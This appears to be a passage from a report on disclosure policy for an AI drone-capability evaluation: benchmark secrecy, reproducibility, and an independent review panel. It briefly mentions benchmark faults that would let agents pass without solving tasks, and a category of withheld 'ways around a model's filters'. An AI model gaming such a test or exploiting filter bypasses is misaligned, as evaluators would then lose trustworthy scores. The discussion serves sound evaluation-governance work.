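Josh Holder keeps the code of his DroneBench closed so that future scores remain trustworthy and developers don't compete to improve their models on its tasks. Anyone who wants to extend the benchmark can write to him. Andon Labs described its own Drone-Bench publicly but kept the benchmark itself from Anthropic.

Both arrangements protect against training on the test. If the university's simulated course became public, a developer could train a model on it, perhaps by accident while collecting data from the web. The model's score would then rise without the model getting better at unfamiliar courses. But keeping the test private also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. If Holder's simulator had a fault that let agents pass without solving the task, only he and the people he had admitted could find it.

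Errors of this kind are common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain serious coding errors. When other researchers reanalyzed data from studies in the social and behavioral sciences, 74% of the new analyses reached the same general conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original figure. Repeating a study with new participants typically produced an effect less than half as large. If the university's 31-point uplift shrank in the same way, the true uplift would be about 15 points, which counts as small under the example thresholds.

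Misuse is the other reason for secrecy. In *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a LessWrong discussion of Drone-Bench, one participant conceded that such tests are "for sure dual use" but thought it better to know. Another worried that a published score could prompt a country that had fallen behind to catch up, starting a race in something nobody had been thinking about. This is a weak argument for hiding drone scores in 2026, when armies already use autonomous drones and companies advertise them, but a better one for withholding the material that would save a builder work.

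The university can therefore decide separately about each kind of material.

| Material | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, scores, intervals and analysis code | Everyone | Readers need them to check the result, and they don't help anyone build a drone |
| Anonymous results for each participant | Everyone, if participants consent | Other researchers can try a different analysis |
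| Practice course | Everyone | Later teams can prepare under the same conditions |
| Scored course | Reviewers now, everyone once a new course replaces it | Developers could train on it |
| Best programs and conversations with the unfiltered model | Reviewers only | They could save a builder weeks of work |
| Ways around a model's filters | The developer and reviewers | The developer needs time to fix them |

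*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a similar compromise. A developer may black out the dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how hard it is. It may also withhold other sensitive details from the report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and that body confirms in the report what it received. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with the standard, notes that several companies already share many details with such institutes. It argues that wider publication would still help, because more experts could suggest improvements to the tests.

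For the drone study, an outside panel could do this job, perhaps made up of a roboticist, a statistician who works on trials, and someone who studies how armed groups use drones. None of them should work for the developer or depend on it for money. They would read the plan before registration. After the trial, they would get the scored course, the programs and the full data, rerun the analysis, and fly a few of the programs themselves. Their signed statement would list what they checked, what they couldn't check and where they disagreed with the university.

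The panel should not be able to block the paper, because the university could lose its legal exemption for open research if the panel had a right of approval. The panel can advise the university to leave out a program or a conversation. Lawyers should check whether panel members from other countries may see the withheld code.

A panel of three will miss things that a hundred readers would notice, and it can't replace a second trial with new participants. Its members may also start to share the university's assumptions if they review every study it runs, so some should change each time. A panel is still much better than asking readers to trust the people who ran the test. If the university prepared several courses of equal difficulty at the start, it could publish each one after use, with its scores and known faults, and keep the rest for later models.
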